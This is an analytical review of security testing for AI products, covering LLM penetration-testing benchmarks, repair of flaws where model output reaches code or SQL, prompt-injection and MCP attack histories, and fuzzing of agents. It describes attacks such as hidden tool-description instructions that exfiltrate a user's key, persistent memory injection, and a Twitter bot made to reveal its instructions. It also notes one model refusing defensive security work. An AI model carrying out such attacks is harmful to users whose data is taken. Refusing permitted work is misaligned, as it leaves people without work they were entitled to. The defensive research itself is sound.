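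In the first stage, each model received a profile of the target and planned web searches for weaknesses that might affect it. The researchers compared the resulting weaknesses with a list that human experts had compiled for the target. On average, the models found 45% of the listed weaknesses, but only 17% of those without a CVE ID, such as weak passwords and faulty configurations.

The models also made many wrong guesses. Across the 12 environments, the average model listed about 105 weaknesses without CVE IDs, of which about 12 were correct. The experts had listed 83 such weaknesses.

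Yang and colleagues blame the lack of structured data. CVE records follow a fixed format, whereas information about other weaknesses is scattered across blogs, forums and issue trackers, often in inconsistent terms. This supports the idea that missing records make testing harder. But a weak password is specific to one installation, so a model would have to check for it even if every known flaw were perfectly documented.

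Models sometimes failed even when a target's flaws were publicly recorded. One target ran JimuReport, a reporting tool with recorded flaws that let attackers run code. Most models overlooked these flaws and concentrated on Spring Boot, the framework underneath.

In a separate test of complete attacks, the researchers gave GPT-4o the experts' list of weaknesses instead of letting it compile its own. The success rate rose from 31% to 50% over 36 runs. The better information helped, but GPT-4o received it during the test, so the result does not show what effect more training examples would have had.

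Scoring testers by the share of known flaws they find also introduces bias because, as *SWE-Test* (2026) points out, nobody knows every vulnerability in a real codebase. A model can even lose points for finding a real flaw that the experts missed.

### The strong record on conventional software

The newest models do far better on conventional security work than these older tests suggest. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Anthropic has reported that current models can find previously unknown flaws in well-tested software without a specialised scaffold. Dahiya and colleagues also found more than 100 such flaws in popular open-source projects, although models did poorly on parts of their benchmark.

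Comparing the 96.3% directly with AIRTBench's 49% for prompt injection would be misleading, because the models are a generation or more apart and the AIRTBench figure is an average over single attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 61% of challenges in at least one of ten attempts, which is a closer comparison, but that result still comes from an older model and a different set of tasks.

There is less evidence about AI products. A group at California State University, San Bernardino reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 on AI agents that carry out penetration tests. Markovic (2026) describes the review in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* but does not report how many of the studies attacked AI products. Markovic mentions one clear case, in which hostile web content planted instructions in a web agent's long-term memory that persisted into later sessions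 and on other websites.

The published lists of discoveries also tend to name conventional software. Dahiya and colleagues' examples include Kubernetes Dashboard, the automation tool Rundeck and the blockchain software Java Tron. Among these studies, the clearest discoveries in AI software are the 117 behavioural weaknesses in coding agents. Success on conventional code shows that a model can read programs and pursue an attack, but not how well it finds flaws that depend on another model's behaviour.

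### Repairing flaws that need a model

The closest comparison between AI-specific and conventional flaws comes from repair tests. Ma and colleagues turned the LLM-related records from their census into 116 repair tasks, 41 for LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 75 for conventional flaws in AI software. They tested all 20 combinations of five repair tools (Agentless, Aider, AutoCodeRover, OpenHands and SWE-agent) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). Agentless and AutoCodeRover support only Python, so they attempted fewer tasks.

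Each tool received the vulnerable program and a description of the flaw, but no information about the official repair. A patch counted as successful only if the program built correctly, none of the attack tests exploited it, and its normal features still worked. The attack tests included variations on the original exploit, so blocking one string was not enough.

On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of the conventional ones, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. The gap depended strongly on the tool and model. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 53.7% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 56.0% of the conventional ones, and SWE-agent with the same model came within three points. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 repaired 29.3% and 52.0%.

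The type of flaw mattered even more. This table adds up the attempts by all 20 combinations:

| What the product does with the model's output | Flaws | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs generated code or expressions | 20 | 135 of 400 | 34% |
| Runs a generated database query | 7 | 16 of 132 | 12% |
| Performs a tool action | 7 | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| Displays the output | 4 | 5 of 64 | 8% |
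| Parses or dispatches the output | 3 | 33 of 60 | 55% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws involving generated code are easier to repair because the dangerous call is usually obvious and in one place. By contrast, a patch for a tool action has to block harmful uses while leaving the agent able to do its job. Some categories are so small that one unusually easy or difficult flaw could change the ranking.

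### Why the repairs failed

Most failed patches either stopped the attacks or kept the program's features working, but not both. Of the 571 unsuccessful attempts, 219 (38%) preserved the features but left at least one attack open. Another 120 (21%) stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate feature. In 102 attempts, the tool produced no usable patch.

One example is CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data. The library ran SQL that a model wrote directly in the SQLite database. An attacker could create files on the machine by getting the model to write a command that attached a new database file.

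The repair agent added a filter that searched the generated SQL for dangerous words such as "attach". The filter also blocked harmless queries that used the word as a name, for instance for a column. The developers instead used SQLite's permission system, which checks what a query is about to do and blocks it from attaching a database, but still allows ordinary reads, whatever names they contain.

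Another failed patch was for CVE-2024-3402, the ChuanhuChatGPT flaw in which the program displayed unsafe HTML from the model. The agent cleaned the text in the step that converts messages. Some messages skipped that step because they were already in the right format, so an attack could still get through. The official fix cleaned every message just before display.

In both cases, the agent identified the flaw but put the protection in the wrong place. Models might learn to protect the sensitive operation itself from more examples of good repairs, but a clear instruction to do so might work just as well.

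Mao and colleagues found some evidence that targeted repairs work. They wrote defences against the specific conditions that let attacks on coding agents succeed. These defences reduced attackers' success rate by 41 percentage points on one benchmark and outperformed the best general-purpose defence by 14 points on average.

### How firm the repair gap is

The 10.8-point gap could arise because LLM-in-the-loop flaws differ in other ways, such as programming language or severity. Ma and colleagues calculated odds ratios to check this. The odds of a repair are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that both classes of flaw were equally likely to be repaired successfully, and a ratio below 1 would mean that LLM-in-the-loop flaws were less likely to be.

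The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.578. The 36.6% success rate on conventional flaws corresponds to odds of about 0.58. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio gives about 0.33, or a success rate of 25%, close to the observed result.

Adjusting for one factor at a time changed the odds ratio little. It was 0.567 after adjusting for the repair tool, 0.586 for programming language, 0.557 for severity and 0.595 for disclosure year. All of the 95% confidence intervals were below 1, but some were only just below it. The interval for the repair tool ran from 0.325 to 0.987.

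When the researchers combined all the factors, the odds ratio rose to 0.776. With the same 36.6% baseline, the success rate would be about 31%, which would close roughly half of the gap. They treat the result as further confirmation that LLM-in-the-loop flaws are harder to repair, but give no confidence interval. If the uncertainty were similar to the unadjusted estimate's, the interval would run from about 0.47 to 1.28, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

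The test also has some narrower limits:

- **Few flaws.** Twenty combinations produce hundreds of attempts, but these still cover only 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws.
- **Replayed outputs.** The tests used fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model. This makes the results repeatable and suits a test of the surrounding code, but it does not measure how easily an attacker could manipulate the model.
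- **A weak outside comparison.** The paper also reports a 15.5-point gap with conventional software. That figure matches the average of seven published scores, six of which come from SWE-bench, a test of fixing ordinary bugs.
- **An apparent error.** For Aider with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the categories add up to 11 repairs but the stated total is 4. For Aider with MiniMax-M2.5, they add up to 4 and the total is 11. The category counts were probably swapped, which would not affect the overall average.

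### Other explanations for poor results

Even if the gap were firm, it could arise because LLM-in-the-loop flaws require more work. Their official patches changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for conventional flaws in AI software. The odds ratios do not adjust for patch size.

People also find some attacks on AI much harder than others. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges against LLM applications. Of the 217 players who solved at least one challenge, about 98% solved the introductory one but only 34% solved the last, which required several steps to get past access controls and read private performance reviews. Among the 124 who had solved at least ten challenges, 59% solved the last. Experience and persistence may explain some of this difference, but the last challenge was clearly harder.

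Changing the scaffold can have a large effect without any change in training. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, removing the component that regularly reviews the tester's findings lowered success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new tasks by almost 18 points. Dahiya and colleagues gave their agent written procedures, which more than doubled the number of flaws it found.

In *PentestEval*, about half of the errors models made when narrowing down lists of weaknesses involved version numbers. Some models misread a version range written in mathematical symbols but understood it when the researchers wrote it in words, so more vulnerability records in the same symbolic format might not have helped.

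Refusals can also be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.4 repeatedly refused security work in the tests by Dahiya and colleagues, so its score is a poor measure of its knowledge. Yang and colleagues recorded the few explicit refusals separately instead of counting them as failures. Refusals are less likely to explain the repair gap, because a request to fix a described flaw is plainly defensive.

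A tester also needs to know when an attack has succeeded. AIRTBench determined this by checking each submitted flag automatically. Its models submitted 73,182 wrong flags and completed 1,652 successful runs, or about 44 wrong flags per successful run. A real support assistant has no flag to check, so similar guessing would produce many false reports.

Success can be hard to define even in a controlled contest. Bozdemir and colleagues found that some teams solved the final challenge without using the feature the designers had expected them to attack. The organisers accepted these solutions because they judged only the outcome. A benchmark that checks for one expected method could record such a success as a failure.

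### An experiment that could isolate training data

Nobody appears to have varied the number of AI-specific flaws in a model's training data while keeping everything else constant. Luo and colleagues showed that training on recordings of repairs helps, but they did not report separate results for AI-specific flaws. A more direct experiment could work as follows:

1. **Build matched applications.** In one version, a visitor's text goes straight into a database query. In the other, a language model writes the query from the visitor's text. The two should be as similar as possible in length, complexity and the size of the repair they need. The researchers should keep them private so that no model can have seen the answers.
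2. **Train copies of one model.** One copy receives examples of AI-specific flaws, another the same amount of material about conventional flaws, and a third ordinary code. Further copies could receive 10, 100 or 1,000 AI-specific examples to see whether the benefit grows.
3. **Keep the test conditions the same.** Every copy gets the same scaffold, tools and time. Some applications should contain no flaw, so that the researchers can measure false positives. Refusals should have their own category.
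4. **Define success in advance.** For example, an attack might have to change a particular database entry in at least three of ten runs. An ordinary program can check this without relying on a model's judgement.

If scarcity matters, AI-specific examples should improve results on AI-specific flaws more than the same amount of conventional security material. If both help equally, the models probably needed more security material of any kind. If neither helps much but a better scaffold does, developers should work on the scaffold. Testing discovery and repair separately would show whether examples help with one more than the other.

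Most models have already been trained on text about prompt injection, so adding examples would measure only the benefit of having more. To measure the effect of having none, researchers would have to remove the relevant documents and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did with a smaller model for ordinary facts.

The experiment would also need far more than 41 flaws. If one group of models repaired 25.8% of flaws and another repaired 36.6%, researchers would need about 290 flaws per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes one attempt per flaw and separate flaws for each group. Giving every copy the same flaws would reduce that number, but researchers would probably still have to construct many of the flaws.

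Researchers could run a cheaper test by leaving the model unchanged and putting 0, 5 or 20 past cases in its prompt. This would show whether a tester can make up for missing training examples by supplying them in the prompt, but it would not measure the effect of training data.

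## Field records: how long testing takes to reach new AI products

Within four days of the first public description of prompt injection, people were exploiting it in a live product. The earliest known CVE record came almost seven months later, and MITRE took more than two years to add prompt injection to its weakness catalogue. The first published attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects language models to tools, took months to appear, but official guidance and scanner checks again seem to have come last.

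### Prompt injection since 2022

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write something else. Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were already building products on GPT-3, so the same attack could work on many of those products.

On 15 September, a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The attack took one sentence of ordinary English, so they didn't need a database of earlier flaws. The bot replied in public, so anyone could copy what worked.

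The earliest known CVE record for prompt injection is the LangChain record, which MITRE published on 5 April 2023, 206 days after Goodside's examples. Nobody publicly reported the LangChain flaw during the first 141 of those days. There may be an earlier record that describes a prompt injection without using the term.

The first testing guidance is harder to date. Willison was discussing possible defences within a week of Goodside's examples, and MITRE published a catalogue entry with detection methods 26 months after them. Useful guidance therefore arrived sometime between the two.

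Scanner support is harder still, because the term can mean two things. A scanner can recognise an old version of LangChain from its version number, which requires only a CVE record. Testing for prompt injection requires a way to attack a model and recognise whether the attack succeeded, so a scanner that recognises the old version may still be unable to test any other product for prompt injection.

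### The Model Context Protocol since 2024

An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a company's files. An MCP client, such as a coding assistant, passes the server's description of each tool to a model, and the model selects which tools to use.

The security company Tenable was investigating a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, three to four months after the protocol's release in November 2024. The program accepted requests without checking who had sent them, so an attacker could run commands on a developer's computer. Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* dates the company's first request for a vendor contact to 6 March 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) dates the CVE record to 13 June, 99 days after that request.

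The earliest known CVE record for an MCP product came a month before that, on 12 May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-47274* (2025) describes how ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, stored secrets unencrypted, a conventional flaw like the later one.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published an attack that needs a model to work. According to mcp-security-workshop's *mcp vulnerability catalog* (2026), a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers, which looked to the user like a simple sum. The tool's full description, which the model read, contained hidden instructions to read the user's private login key and send it along with the numbers.

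The catalogue lists 15 attacks that work mainly by influencing what a model reads or what a user approves. Seven date from April 2025, and Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits published six of those. None of the 15 has a CVE ID in the catalogue, whereas all ten entries in its section on command injection and remote code execution have at least one. Measuring the delay by CVE records alone would therefore miss these early attacks on models.

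The first documented malicious MCP server outside research, a package called postmark-mcp, appeared in September 2025. It imitated a legitimate email service and behaved normally for 15 versions. The next version added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the attacker. That attack also worked without manipulating a model.

By June 2025, the MCP specification prohibited servers from accepting access tokens issued for other services. In December 2025, the security company Appsecco released deliberately vulnerable MCP servers for people to practise on. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published on 20 May 2026, advises organisations to scan their networks for exposed servers and names four specialised tools for doing so. The agency also concluded that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed.

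Vulners' *EUVD-2025-20870* shows that Nuclei, a widely used open-source scanner, has a check for the MCP Inspector flaw, and dates the check 8 June 2026. This is the best available date and is 360 days after the CVE record, but it may be the date of an update to an older check.

| Milestone | Prompt injection | Time since description | MCP | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11 September 2022 | – | November 2024 | – |
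| First published attack on a model | 11 September 2022 | 0 days | April 2025 | 5 months |
| First known exploit outside research | 15 September 2022 | 4 days | September 2025 | 10 months |
| Earliest known CVE record | 5 April 2023 | 206 days | 12 May 2025 | About 6 months |
| Official testing guidance | By November 2024 | 26 months at most | By 20 May 2026 | 18 months at most |
| Check in a widely used scanner | No reliable date | – | By 8 June 2026 | 19 months at most |

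The two histories start from different events. The prompt injection history starts when someone described the attack, by which time vulnerable products already existed, while the MCP history starts at MCP's release, when few people were using it. This explains some of the difference between four days and ten months.

CVE data can also give misleading dates. Many of the source records for *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* gave only the year, and the researchers' software converted these to 1 January. The paper places 14 of its 24 records in January 2025, which looks like a burst of discoveries two months after the protocol's release. The researchers flagged the problem and warned against drawing conclusions about particular months.

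An earlier example did not always prevent the same mistake. Attackers could reach MCP Inspector through DNS rebinding, a decades-old technique in which a malicious web page makes the victim's browser send requests to a program on the victim's computer. After the Inspector record appeared in June 2025, researchers found the same weakness in an MCP server for the Neo4j database in September and in another server, Vet, in October. The official development kits for Python and TypeScript had it too, even though the MCP specification mentioned the necessary check, and more records would not have helped developers who weren't applying that advice.

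### SQL injection as a comparison

It is not unusual for a new kind of attack to go six or seven months without a CVE record. According to *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026), SQL injection became public in 1998, but MITRE did not launch the CVE system until September 1999. A CVE record for SQL injection therefore could not have appeared until at least eight months after the attack became public, which is longer than prompt injection or MCP took to get one.

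This comparison favors AI, because people who find flaws today can use CVE, which did not exist in 1998. It still shows that records are normally scarce at first. Before CVE, information about vulnerabilities was scattered across proprietary databases, so the first people to test for SQL injection had even less to learn from than the first people to test for prompt injection.

Developers can prevent most SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. In September 2022, Willison hoped AI companies could offer something similar for prompts, but by April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing language models.

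Testing for prompt injection takes longer than testing for SQL injection, however many examples the tester has seen. A tester can look for SQL injection by checking whether the developer used parameterised queries, but prompt injection requires working out what each product might do after an attacker has misled its model. The first attack or record may not take unusually long to appear for AI products, but routine, thorough testing could take longer.

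### Which exploited flaws scanners recognise

Scanner makers have covered the AI flaws that attackers are known to use, but their coverage of other high-risk flaws is patchy. The security company Expel selected 33 CVE records from ten AI tools and checked whether Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, three major scanner makers, had published an identifier for each. Expel's article has no date, but its latest data is from 19 August 2026.

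Expel reports overall coverage of 60%. With 33 flaws and three scanners, there are 99 possible matches, and the percentages for individual tools correspond to about 62 actual matches. Coverage was 100% for Langflow and Ollama, 44% for LangChain, Claude and OpenClaw, and 22% for Hugging Face. Langflow raises the total considerably because Expel chose six of its flaws and three from each of the other tools. Without Langflow, coverage falls to about 54%.

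Expel also checked the 11 AI-related flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Scanners covered 94% of these, or 31 of 33 possible matches. Expel thinks publicity explains the difference, since scanner makers rush to add a flaw when its exploitation makes the news. If so, scanners may not check for a little-publicized flaw even when a working exploit is public.

True coverage may be higher than Expel's figures. For Tenable, Expel counted only one group of checks in the Nessus scanner and left out the modules for web applications, cloud services and containers. Qualys rarely makes its identifiers public. But even when an identifier is published, the scanner may still miss the flaw on a real network.

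Expel's headline claim that only 4.2% of AI-related CVE records have evidence of exploitation is less reliable. The 33 flaws it lists with such evidence would be 2.6% of the more than 1,250 records it says it tracks. The 4.2% roughly matches 33 out of the 770 records for the ten tools, but Expel lists exactly three such flaws for nine of the tools, which suggests that it stopped at the top three. It also counts demonstration code and predicted risk scores as evidence, so the figure does not measure how many flaws attackers have used.

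Most of the exploited flaws are conventional. Six of the 11 in CISA's catalogue are in Langflow, and Expel traces them to missing login checks, misplaced trust in other websites and similar mistakes. The flaw in LangChain's math chain is one of the few among the 33 that clearly depend on a model. Even complete coverage of this list would mainly help organisations find outdated software, and would do little to help a company test its own assistant.

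### Langflow: 20 hours from advisory to attack

Attackers can act much faster than scanner makers once a record gives them enough detail. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes what happened after a critical flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, became public. Langflow let people without an account build public workflows, and its server ran any Python code in the workflows they submitted, so an attacker could take control with one web request.

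GitHub published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig, a security company, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours and recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after publication. Less than five hours later, another attacker copied a decoy server's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys for other services.

No demonstration exploit was public at the time, but the advisory named the vulnerable address and explained how code could enter through a workflow, which was enough for attackers to write their own exploits. Some appear to have written a private check for Nuclei and used it to search the internet for vulnerable servers. The official Nuclei collection still had no check for the flaw when Sysdig published its findings on 19 March. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March, eight days after the advisory.

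Sysdig recorded six internet addresses in the first 48 hours, but there may have been as few as two attackers, because four of the addresses sent identical code and the other two shared a server for stolen data.

Attackers also move this fast against other software. According to Zero Day Clock figures cited by Sysdig, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Sysdig also says organisations typically take about 20 days to install a patch. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, so it benefits from stressing how little time defenders have, but its timestamps for Langflow are specific and come from its own servers.

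The attackers did not need experience with language models, because Langflow made a familiar mistake: it ran code from a stranger's web request. The case therefore shows how quickly people can exploit a conventional flaw in a new AI product. A flaw that depends on a model might take longer to exploit, since an attacker would have to find a prompt that works and perhaps send it several times.

### Coding agents and model servers at Pwn2Own

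Expert testers find serious flaws in AI products when they have a reason to look. At the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin, held from 14 to 16 May 2026, contestants tried to break into ten of the 13 AI products on offer. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes the results, and its author helped disclose some of the flaws confidentially.

| Product | What it does | Result |
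|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | Five teams: one failed and one repeated a known flaw |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | Four teams: two repeated flaws found earlier in the contest |
| Cursor | Coding agent | Two teams, both fully successful |
| Ollama | Runs models on a user's own machine | One team found two flaws, one already known but unpatched |
| LM Studio | Runs models on a user's own machine | Two teams found a variety of flaws |
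| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Gives isolated programs access to graphics processors | Three attempts, two successful |
| Nvidia Megatron Bridge | Converts models between formats | Four teams, the last of which repeated a known flaw |
| Chroma | Database for retrieving text | One team found a remote exploit |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Database | One failed attempt |

The tenth product was LiteLLM, for which the article gives no result.

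The weaknesses in the three coding agents had similar causes. The agents rely on ordinary developer tools that have gained many powerful features, which an attacker who can influence an agent can misuse. The agents also ask people to approve risky actions that those people may not be able to judge. A tester who understood these two problems in one coding agent would know roughly where to look in the next.

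The repeated discoveries support this. Of the 11 attempts on coding agents, only one failed, and three of the other ten duplicated earlier findings. Either these products had fairly few accessible flaws, or the teams were all looking in the same places. In both cases, the contestants were finding flaws faster than they could have learned about these products from public records.

Trend Micro published the article while the details were still confidential, so the article does not show how many of the flaws needed a model. Some of the other products have flaws that clearly do not need one. The Nvidia toolkit, for example, is part of the software that isolates programs from one another, and an attacker would usually need access to one of those programs first.

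At the disclosures the author attended, nearly all the competing teams had used a language model to help write the required technical report, and many had used a coding agent to search for flaws. Everyone who searched with an agent reported a high rate of false positives, but the article gives no figures. The author notes that ordinary bug hunting also leads to many dead ends, and considers speed the main benefit of using an agent.

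In a larger study by the same company, *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 open-source MCP server projects and found that 4.1% of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. At that rate, a team would have to check about 24 reports to find one exploitable flaw. Some of the other 23 might be real coding mistakes that an attacker cannot reach, rather than false positives.

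Competition results are a poor guide to the average AI product. The organisers received more entries than they could accept, and unusually many teams then withdrew. The contestants also chose their targets partly by the prize and the chance of success. Ollama, for example, is awkward to attack because its frequent updates can make weeks of work on an exploit useless.

### Bounties, paid tests and a survey

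HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, has less to offer on AI-specific flaws than its size might suggest. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Prins gives an early account of autonomous agents on the platform. One of them, XBOW, reached the top of the US leaderboard by reputation. Prins credits its "validators", which check a suspected flaw before XBOW reports it.

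A leaderboard position does not show how many of the reports concerned AI products or how many were wrong, and Prins gives neither count. Prins does say that false reports from language models were becoming more common and could be hard to tell from real ones. HackerOne could profit from this problem because it sells a tool for checking reports.

Paid penetration tests provide better evidence about severity and repair. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from Cobalt, which sells such tests. Cobalt rated nearly a third of the findings in its AI tests as high risk. That is 2.7 times the average for conventional software, which implies a conventional rate of about 12%.

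Customers had fixed only 38% of the flaws that Cobalt found in LLM applications, the lowest share for any type of product it tests. For the flaws they did fix, the average time to repair rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt takes the rise as a sign that teams are dealing with harder flaws, but it could also mean that customers are fixing older ones. The average leaves out the 62% of flaws that remain open, so fixing several that are a year old would raise it even though repairs had improved.

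Cobalt's customers are also probably not typical. A company may pay for a test because it already suspects a problem or is about to release a risky feature. Even so, a low repair rate is consistent with the lack of a general fix for prompt injection, and it suggests that finding flaws sooner would not by itself make these products safe.

Muncaster's headline figure of 9% is the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing, not the share that trust it. It comes from Cobalt's survey of around 450 security professionals in 2025 and 2026, in which that share fell from 29% to 9%. Someone can trust an automated scanner and still want a person to check its work. Cobalt sells human testing and benefits from two other results in the survey: 47% preferred a combination of automated and human testing, and 78% said fully automated tools had missed critical flaws.

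### More testing, more products or more flaws

The number of recorded AI flaws equals the number of AI products multiplied by the average number of flaws per product, the share of those flaws that testers find, and the share of found flaws that are recorded. A rise in recorded flaws therefore does not necessarily mean that AI products are becoming less secure.

If 1,000 products had ten flaws each, testers found 2% of the flaws, and half of those findings got a CVE ID, the database would contain 100 records. Doubling the number of products, the flaws per product, the share of flaws found, or the share of findings that get an ID would raise the total to 200, and the database would look the same in all four cases.

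The catalogue of MCP attacks cites two counts of MCP servers in public registries: about 3,500 in April 2025 and 67,057 in October. The two research teams used different registries, so the true growth was probably smaller, but there were clearly many more servers to test by October.

More of the testing also involves AI. *SoK* (2026) examined 304,028 CVE records published from 2018 through October 2026 and found about 2,600 that credit an LLM-based system with the discovery. That is less than 1%, but such systems are recent, so their share of new records must be higher. The count also leaves out vulnerabilities whose finders used a language model without mentioning it.

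Search effort alone can greatly change the results. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four searches for active MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. The first, a trial run with fewer sources, confirmed 72 servers. By the end of the month, the researchers had confirmed about 640. Nearly all of the increase must have come from better searching, because the number of servers cannot have grown ninefold in two weeks.

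The number of recorded vulnerabilities also depends on the rules for counting them. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* reports that Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee, counted 99 MCP-related CVE records in 2025. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* includes only 24, although it covers two more months. A researcher who used the smaller count for one year and the larger for the next would see a fourfold rise caused only by the difference in counting rules.

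Researchers could separate these explanations by testing a random sample of products every few months, using the same methods and hours each time. If flaws per product rose, the products would be getting worse. If they stayed level while CVE records increased, the increase would have to come from more products, more testing or more reporting. Researchers could also estimate the delay by recording when each product was released and when someone first tested it.

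*Exposed by Design* comes closest to this. It ran the same automated audit on 414 servers, which could serve as a baseline if repeated. But it covered only servers the researchers could find and reach over the internet. Those 414 were about 2% of the more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints in a May 2026 estimate. The company behind the article on Kjoelen's count, which sells software for finding MCP servers, says it routinely finds them on developers' laptops in heavily regulated organisations. An internet search would miss most of those servers, which a fair sample would have to include.

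## Tool evaluations: finding AI-specific flaws without past examples

A tester who has no record of a similar flaw can study the product itself. The source code shows where text from outsiders enters and which operations could do damage, so the tester can look for a path from one to the other. The tester can also attack a copy of the product thousands of times and learn from the attempts that work. If these methods reliably find AI-specific flaws, the shortage of past examples is a smaller obstacle than it appears from the database counts.

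### Source-to-sink analysis

Source-to-sink analysis, also called taint analysis, marks data from an outsider as "tainted" and follows it through a program:

1. List the sinks, such as functions that run code, query a database, open a file or display a page.
2. List the sources. In an ordinary web application, these are the places where the program receives a visitor's input.
3. Follow the data. If the program joins tainted text to another string or passes it to another function, the result is tainted too.
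4. Look for protection along the way. A check that accepts only whole numbers removes the taint, because an attacker cannot fit a command into a number.
5. Report every unprotected route. A tester can then confirm each one by sending a harmless value along it.

The analyst covers an LLM-based product by adding the model's output to the list of sources and keeping the same sinks. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) likewise treats LLMs as a possible new source of untrusted data for existing sinks. The method needs few AI-specific records because analysts already know from decades of conventional flaws which functions are dangerous.

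### The Langroid flaw, step by step

CVE-2025-46725, the flaw in Langroid's document-chat agent, is a short example of such a route. MITRE's *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in LanceDocChatAgent through vector_store* (2025), the official record, names the functions involved:

1. Someone sends the agent a message.
2. The model writes a query plan, which has a field called `dataframe_calc` for a calculation.
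3. The agent passes the contents of that field to the function `compute_from_docs()`.
4. This function passes them to `eval()` in pandas, which evaluates the expression.

The last function is the sink. An analyst who listed only the user's message as a source would lose track of the data at the second step, where the model writes the field. If the analyst also counts model output as a source, the remaining steps are easy to trace.

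Like the LangChain record, this one gives only a general weakness type, code injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the scoring system and 9.8 under version 3. Langroid 0.53.15 fixed the flaw by cleaning input by default to stop the most common attacks, and the project added warnings about the risk to its documentation.

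Filters like this one make it harder to check for protection, because an analyst has to decide whether they work. Langroid's table-chat agent had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-46724, and NIST's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* describes a way around the filter meant to fix it. In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* described another incomplete safeguard in the same agent and in the component that stores documents for retrieval. That makes at least four Langroid records in which model output reached an evaluation function. Its developers had examples of the flaw but kept trying to make a dangerous function safe.

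### What changes when a model is in the path

A language model may copy its input, summarise it, translate it or ignore it, so a tool cannot determine from the code alone whether an outsider controls the output. It can either treat the output as if an outsider controls it or run the product to test this.

The assumption misses few routes but causes false positives. For example, a program may send its model only a fixed question that the developer wrote, which an outsider cannot influence. Cheng (2026) examined which pieces of text inserted into a prompt carry over into the output. Four of Cheng's categories accounted for nearly all the cases where nothing carried over, so a tool could filter out those categories. In files with such cases, this filtering reduced the code to examine by a modest 15% on average.

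Running the product gives firmer evidence, but the tester needs a working copy and prompts that make the model trigger the flaw. The result also applies only to the model the tester used.

### AgentFuzz: searching for a prompt that works

Fuzzing means sending a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. Ordinary fuzzers change inputs at random, which rarely produces a sensible request to an AI agent. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, which uses a language model to write the requests. It is the only such system in Chitraju and Pritom's review.

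AgentFuzz works as follows:

1. It searches the agent's code for calls to dangerous functions on a list that the researchers compiled, then traces backward to find which functions lead to each call.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. The model gets one worked example, in which a function called "calculator" suggests a request to do some arithmetic.
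3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent and records which functions the agent calls.
4. It scores all the requests so far and picks the best one to revise.
5. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If a condition in the code blocked the route, a mathematical solver finds a value that satisfies the condition, and AgentFuzz puts that value into the request.
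6. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value, such as an instruction to print a number, and automatically checks whether it arrives.

The score for a request is F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P. S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions the agent called match the target. D is 1 divided by the number of steps remaining between the request and the sink, or 0 if AgentFuzz cannot find a path. P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already picked the request, plus 0.1 for each time it has picked the same route.

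A request with a rating of 8 that comes within two steps of the sink would score 4.25. After five selections of both the request and its route, the score would fall to 2.75, and AgentFuzz would probably try another request. The rating contributes up to 5 points and the distance at most half a point, so the language model's rating largely determines which requests AgentFuzz keeps trying. Without the rating, AgentFuzz found 27 flaws instead of 34. It found only 19 when it started from standard attack inputs instead of requests written for each function.

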